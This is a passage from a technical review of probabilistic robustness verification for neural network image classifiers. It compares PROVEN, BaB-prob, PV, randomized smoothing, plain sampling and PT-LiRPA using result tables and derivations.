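The test used 30 correctly classified training images for each network and one random rival class per image. Each program had 120 seconds per image to determine whether the original class would beat the rival with a probability of at least 95% under added Gaussian noise, truncated to a ball of radius 0.02 for MNIST or 0.01 for CIFAR-10. In the table, MLP-256-10 is a fully connected network with 10 hidden layers of 256 units, and Conv-32-4 is a CNN with four hidden layers of 32 channels. The last column gives the better of the two BaB-prob versions.

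| Network | PROVEN: success rate, average time | BaB-prob: success rate, average time |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP-256-2 | 70%, 0.02 s | 100%, 0.25 s |
| MNIST MLP-256-10 | 17%, 0.04 s | 97%, 11.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 MLP-256-10 | 50%, 0.04 s | 100%, 7 s or less |
| CIFAR-10 Conv-32-4 | 3%, 0.05 s | 33%, 84.5 s |

PROVEN's success rate drops sharply as networks get deeper, which matches the 2019 results. On the ten-layer MNIST network it settled 5 of 30 cases, while BaB-prob settled 29. The largest CNNs were difficult for both programs, so for most of those images the table can't show whether PROVEN's bound was too loose or the prediction failed to meet the 95% requirement.

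The success rates also count correct "no" answers, which Wang and Tsiotras do not report separately, so some of PROVEN's failures may be images that no valid method could certify. In a smaller test that separates these cases, sampling showed that 24 of 30 random fully connected networks, each with five inputs and 20 hidden units, met the requirement. PROVEN certified only four of the 24 and gave no answer for the rest, while BaB-prob answered correctly for all 30.

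BaB-prob's extra successes took more time, and they are also not completely certain. Wang and Tsiotras proved that BaB-prob never gives a wrong answer if the branch probabilities are exact, but calculating them exactly was too slow for high-dimensional Gaussian noise, so they estimated each one from 100,000 random samples. The answers in the experiments therefore have a sampling confidence, which was above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems BaB-prob solved. This confidence is itself approximate, because the formula for it requires the true branch probabilities and Wang and Tsiotras used their estimates instead.

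### Splitting the input instead

Another way to tighten the bounds is to divide the perturbation ball into smaller boxes. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) do this in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* with a program called PV, which calculates bounds for each box. The total probability of the boxes in which the network is certain to behave correctly is a lower bound on the overall probability of correct behavior. Subtracting the total probability of the boxes in which it is certain to fail from 1 gives an upper bound. PV keeps dividing the undecided boxes. Its bounds hold with certainty because they involve no random sampling.

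Wang and Tsiotras compared PV with PROVEN and BaB-prob on networks from VNN-COMP 2025, a competition for verification programs. They replaced the original worst-case perturbations with Gaussian noise. The table shows six of the nine benchmarks, again with the better BaB-prob version.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% |
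| Cersyve | 2–5 | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| ReluSplitter, MNIST | 784 | 19% | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

PV does better on ACAS Xu and LinearizeNN because these networks have few inputs to divide. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units but only five inputs, so halving the range of every input once creates 32 boxes. Doing the same for a 784-pixel image would create 2⁷⁸⁴. PROVEN does much better than PV on CIFAR-100, although it does no splitting and takes 0.17 seconds on average. Wang and Tsiotras doubled this benchmark's original noise sizes, which were too small to be challenging, so the 49% depends partly on that choice.

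*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) builds on an earlier method for ReLU networks that represents uncertain inputs with probability boxes. A probability box sets upper and lower limits on a distribution, so it can describe noise whose exact distribution is unknown. The earlier method gives guaranteed bounds, but they tend to be too conservative.

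Li and colleagues try to choose better boxes. Their program samples inputs, keeps mainly those near the boundary between correct and incorrect behaviour, and fits a regression tree that divides the input space along that boundary. CROWN then checks each box. The random samples affect only where the program divides the space, so they do not weaken the guarantee.

On nine ACAS Xu networks, this left a gap of 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points between the lower and upper bounds, smaller in every case than the gap from ProbStar, an existing method. The highest lower bound was 98.5%, too low for a 99.99% certificate. The gaps were wider on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, at 8 to 65 percentage points. Li and colleagues did not test their program on images or compare it with PROVEN, and they acknowledge that in the worst case the number of boxes still grows rapidly as inputs are added.

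## PROVEN compared with worst-case verification, randomized smoothing and sampling

PROVEN, worst-case verification and randomized smoothing each compute a radius, but their guarantees differ. The table also includes plain sampling, which runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and counts how often the prediction changes.

| Method | Classifier covered | Perturbations covered | Promise | Chance that the certificate is wrong |
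|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case verification | Original network | Every change of up to ε per pixel | The prediction never changes | None |
| PROVEN, bounded noise | Original network | Independent, zero-mean random noise of up to ε per pixel | The prediction survives with at least the chosen probability, such as 99.99% | None |
| Randomized smoothing | Smoothed classifier | Every change of Euclidean length below R | The prediction never changes | Chosen by the user, typically 0.1% |
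| Plain sampling | Original network | Any noise that can be sampled | The prediction survives with at least the chosen probability | Chosen by the user |

The Euclidean length of a perturbation is the 2-norm of its pixel changes. The last column leaves out rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

PROVEN gives no protection against an adversary who chooses the perturbation, since a certified ball can still contain harmful inputs. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared random and adversarial perturbations on a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, letting each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image change by up to 16 of its 255 brightness steps. The network kept 97% of its correct predictions under uniform random noise of that size, but none under AutoAttack, a standard set of attack programs.

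### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing does protect against chosen perturbations, but it replaces the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and outputs the class that the original network predicts most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the top class has probability at least p, with p above one half, the smoothed prediction stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

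R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58.

The proof shows that, among all networks that predict the top class with probability p at the original input, a perturbation δ lowers that probability most for a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Moving the input by δ lowers this classifier's top-class probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. No larger radius can be guaranteed without more information about the network, because this linear classifier fails just beyond R.

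A Euclidean radius also covers changes to every pixel value at once, if each change is small enough. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so R = 0.58 covers any changes of up to 0.58/√3072, or about 0.0105, per value. That is five times PROVEN's average radius for the seven-layer CIFAR network, and the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the changes. On a full-size ImageNet photograph with about 150,000 values, the same R allows only 0.0015 per value, which is less than one brightness step.

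The probability p has to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on p, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a wrong radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound on p is only 0.99993, so R can't exceed 3.8σ. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network and 110 seconds per ImageNet image.

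Smoothing also lowers accuracy in ordinary use, because the original network must learn to classify very noisy images. With σ = 0.25, the ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of images and provably right within a radius of 0.5 on 49%. Each prediction also requires many runs of the network, and with 100 runs the procedure returned no answer 12% of the time.

### PROVEN's bound in the smoothing formula

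The following calculation does not come from either paper. Take a network with two classes and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. PROVEN's Gaussian formula then gives the top class a probability of at least Φ(μ_L/(σ‖A‖₂)), provided the linear bound holds wherever the noise falls. Using this as p in the smoothing formula gives

R = σ · μ_L/(σ‖A‖₂) = μ_L/‖A‖₂.

The noise level cancels, leaving the distance from x0 to the nearest point where the linear bound reaches zero. This distance is also the Euclidean worst-case radius that the bound gives for the original network. In the single-ReLU example from the second section, μ_L/‖A‖₂ is 0.75/1.4, or about 0.54, which is the exact Euclidean radius. This agrees with a proof by Cohen and colleagues that smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged and certifies its true radius.

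So smoothing adds nothing to a linear bound, and on a deep network the combination would do worse than worst-case verification. Noise with σ = 0.25 moves a 784-pixel image by a Euclidean distance of about 7, and the linear bound would have to hold across almost all of the region the noise reaches to certify a radius of perhaps 0.5. Worst-case verification requires the bound to hold only within the radius being certified, where it is much tighter.

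### The case for plain sampling

Anyone who only wants to know how a network handles random noise can test it on randomly drawn noisy images. If the network failed on at least 0.01% of such images, the chance of drawing 69,075 of them without a failure would be under 0.1%. That many successes in a row therefore establish PROVEN's usual 99.99% level with 99.9% sampling confidence. The test needs no linear bounds, works for a network of any size and applies to any noise that a computer can generate, including correlated noise and clipped pixels.

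Anderson and Sojoudi turned this idea into a search for the largest radius and compared it with PROVEN on ten MNIST images per network. They required a probability of 99.9% and used uniform noise.

| MNIST ReLU network | PROVEN: radius, time | Sampling: radius, time |
|---|---|---|
| 2×[1024] | 0.055, 0.9 s | 0.607, 214 s |
| 3×[1024] | 0.035, 22 s | 0.645, 363 s |
| 4×[1024] | 0.013, 67 s | 0.569, 535 s |

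On the deep networks, the sampled radii are 11 to 44 times larger than PROVEN's. In a second experiment with purely linear classifiers, where PROVEN's linear bound is exact, sampling gave radii only about 1.6 times larger. Most of the gap on the deep networks therefore comes from the linear relaxation, and a small part comes from Hoeffding's inequality.

The sampled radii are also conservative. To show that at most a fraction p of noisy images fail, with a chance q of a wrong certificate, Anderson and Sojoudi require (2/p)(ln(1/q) + 1) samples with no failures. For p = 0.1% and q = 0.001%, that is about 25,000 samples, although direct calculation shows that 11,500 are enough. When they allowed a 25% failure rate, a check with more than 48,000 fresh samples per network found actual rates of 0.1% to 0.3%. The rates were this low because a radius at which even a few percent of samples fail will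 almost never pass a test that allows no failures.

Their certificates are slightly weaker than stated because q applies to a single radius, while the search tests several and could give a wrong result at any of them. With 20 steps, the chance of a wrong certificate could reach 0.02% instead of 0.001%, which is still small.

### What PROVEN offers in return

PROVEN has no sampling error, which gives it a minor advantage over sampling. Tripling the number of samples to about 207,000 cuts the chance of a wrong certificate from 0.1% to one in a billion.

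Speed is also a weak argument for PROVEN over sampling. PROVEN was faster in the table above, but those times come from a laptop, and sampling takes less time when the required probability is lower. At 75%, sampling took 1.5 seconds on the four-layer network and PROVEN took 55. Sampling also scales better. Cohen and colleagues ran a 110-layer network 100,000 times on a CIFAR-10 image in 15 seconds.

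PROVEN has a stronger case when the exact noise distribution is unknown. Samples of uniform noise provide evidence only about uniform noise, while Hoeffding's formula covers every distribution of independent, zero-mean noise within the limits.

PROVEN is also useful when failures must be very rare. Showing by sampling that failures occur less than once in a billion draws, with 99.9% confidence, takes 6.9 billion samples without a failure. Certifying the same failure rate with Hoeffding's formula raises the multiplier in PROVEN's test from 4.29 to 6.44. This hardly changes the radius on a deep network, where the collapse of μ_L already limits it. But the worst-case radius on those networks is nearly as large, and it rules out failures altogether.

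Rare-event methods need fewer samples to estimate a very small probability of failure. Wang and colleagues describe one used by Webb and colleagues, multilevel splitting, which breaks the probability into several larger ones. It estimates how often the margin falls below a mild threshold, then how often those cases fall below a stricter one, and so on until the margin reaches zero. For example, six steps with a probability of 10% each give a failure rate of one in a million. Weng and colleagues contrast this estimate with PROVEN's certified bound. Cohen and colleagues decided against the method because it seemed to lack a formal high-probability guarantee.

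Other programs still give a formal guarantee. PROVERO, by Baluta and colleagues, runs tests until it has enough evidence that the failure rate is below a chosen threshold. CC-Cert, co-written by PROVEN co-author Ivan Oseledets, bounds the probability of failure when a perturbation is drawn from a given distribution. It was designed for general image transformations, such as rotation, as well as added noise.

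### PT-LiRPA

PT-LiRPA, a method by Marzari and colleagues, uses samples inside the verifier. It draws random inputs from the perturbation ball, records the lowest and highest values that reach each hidden unit, and uses these as the unit's interval. Bound propagation then runs as usual. Sampled intervals are narrower than calculated ones, so the lines that bound each ReLU fit it more closely. On the two-input network from the first section, with ε = 2, the lower bound on the margin rises from −42 to −34.4, close to the exact minimum of −33.

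The weaker of the paper's two guarantees is that, with a chosen confidence, the linear bound holds for at least a given fraction of the ball. It applies to uniform random noise and requires many samples because every hidden unit needs its own interval. For MNIST 2×[1024], the paper's formula with 350,000 samples per unit and 99% confidence guarantees only about 93% of the ball. Sampling the network's output directly would give a far stronger guarantee.

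The stronger guarantee, which is meant to cover every input in the ball, widens each interval by an estimate of how far the true extreme lies beyond the sampled one, based on the gaps between the most extreme samples. This correction works well with two inputs, where it moves the bound only from −34.4 to −34.9, but it is doubtful for images. Consider a first-layer unit with 784 weights of equal size. An adversary can shift the unit's input by 784 times ε times the weight, but the largest shift among 350,000 uniform samples is only about 75 times ε times the weight, because random changes mostly cancel. The sampled interval is therefore about a tenth as wide as the true one, while the reported corrections for 2×[1024] average about 9% of the sampled value.

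Marzari and colleagues checked one image on this network against an exact solver, and all ten output ranges from PT-LiRPA contained the exact ranges. This is encouraging, but it does not establish 99% confidence against an adversary at the much larger radii that a search is meant to find.

Their headline comparison credits PT-LiRPA with radii up to 3.31 times PROVEN's. They copied the PROVEN figures from the 2019 paper and used different test images for their own. The CROWN baselines show the effect, since the same verifier gives different averages in the two papers:

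| ReLU network | 2019: CROWN, PROVEN (gain) | 2025: CROWN, PT-LiRPA (gain) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×[1024] | 0.0316, 0.0556 (1.76×) | 0.0357, 0.0558 (1.56×) |
| MNIST 3×[1024] | 0.0240, 0.0352 (1.47×) | 0.0311, 0.0665 (2.14×) |
| CIFAR 5×[2048] | 0.00228, 0.00264 (1.16×) | 0.00241, 0.00874 (3.62×) |
| CIFAR 7×[1024] | 0.00189, 0.00209 (1.11×) | 0.00198, 0.00471 (2.37×) |

On the first network, PROVEN and PT-LiRPA certify almost equal radii, and PROVEN improves more over its baseline than PT-LiRPA does over its own. On the deeper networks, PT-LiRPA does much better, even after accounting for the difference in images.

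The paper also lists PROVEN's confidence as "≥ 99%", although the copied radii are for 99.99%. This makes little difference to the radii, because they barely depend on the required probability for these networks. The larger problem is that PROVEN's percentage is the share of noisy images that keep their prediction, whereas PT-LiRPA's is the stated probability that its certificate is correct for every input in the ball. The paper's table also includes randomized smoothing, which certifies a different classifier.

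### Where worst-case verifiers stand

Worst-case verification has improved since 2019. CROWN's main successor is α,β-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to get the best bound and splits unstable ReLUs when that is not enough. Marzari and colleagues describe verifiers from this family as the top performers in recent editions of VNN-COMP. In their tests on problems from the 2022 and 2023 competitions, α,β-CROWN settled all 45 cases of one ACAS Xu property. On a TinyImageNet network with 17 convolutional layers, it settled 18 of 24 cases, given 200 seconds for each.

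PT-LiRPA classified the other six images as robust, with a stated confidence of 99%. Those images have 9,408 input values, so the doubts about sampled intervals apply. These doubts apply less to two more cases it resolved on a CIFAR benchmark, because the perturbation there has only 16 parameters.

PROVEN could benefit from the same progress, because it works with any valid A and d. However, a worst-case verifier adjusts the slopes to maximize μ_L − ε‖A‖₁, while for a 99.99% certificate they would need to maximize μ_L − 4.29 ε‖A‖₂.

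Randomized smoothing still reaches larger images. Cohen and colleagues used it in 2019 to certify 224-by-224 ImageNet photographs, which have 16 times the area of the 56-by-56 TinyImageNet pictures in these tests. It also remains a competitive baseline, with the largest radius of any method (0.0063) on CIFAR 7×[1024] in the 2025 comparison by Marzari and colleagues.

### How recent work measures probabilistic robustness

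Most recent research on random noise estimates robustness from samples without trying to certify it. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods across 229 models and seven datasets. It reports the average probability that a correct prediction stays correct under the noise, and the share of images for which this probability exceeds a threshold. The strictest threshold is 99%, which allows a hundred times as many failures as PROVEN's usual level.

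They found that adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately harmful inputs, usually improves resistance to random noise more than methods designed for that purpose. But both measures count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, and adversarial training reduces the number of those. The last two columns below multiply clean accuracy by the survival rate, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise:

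| Training | Clean accuracy | Survival at ε = 0.03 | Survival at ε = 0.12 | Correct overall at 0.03 | Correct overall at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| With uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

Of the three networks, the adversarially trained one gives the fewest correct answers when the noise is small and the most only when the noise is large.

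All these figures assume a known noise distribution. Wang and colleagues instead train a program to find the most damaging distribution, using a mixture of Gaussians whose shape can depend on the image and its class. For the ResNet-18 mentioned earlier, the survival rate was 97% under uniform noise, 95% under Gaussian noise and 76% under the learned noise.

They present this as a conservative estimate, and it is conservative compared with the fixed distributions. It is not a guaranteed minimum, because the search may miss a worse distribution. The estimate also depends on which distributions are allowed. With no restrictions, the noise could always produce the same harmful input, and the measure would become worst-case robustness. PROVEN's Hoeffding bound gives a guaranteed minimum, but over a narrower set of distributions. Its independence condition excludes the learned noise, which is generated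 at low resolution and then enlarged, so that neighbouring pixels change together.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive a lower bound on the survival probability and train networks to increase it. They write the bound in terms of the distance between two probability distributions, but the terms cancel to leave a simple result:

P(failure) ≤ (average loss under the noise) / (lowest loss at any failure)

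Markov's inequality bounds the probability of failure by the average loss divided by the smallest loss possible at a failure. The loss here is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. At any failure that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Certifying a 99.99% probability of success this way would require an average loss below 0.00007, and estimating that average would itself require samples.

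The bound is more useful as a training target. Maximizing it means minimizing the average loss under Gaussian noise, which ordinary training with noisy images also tries to do. The new method estimates that average from adversarial examples and gives less weight to the most extreme ones. The paper reports that the method consistently improves robustness to random noise, and that the same weighting can help standard adversarial training.
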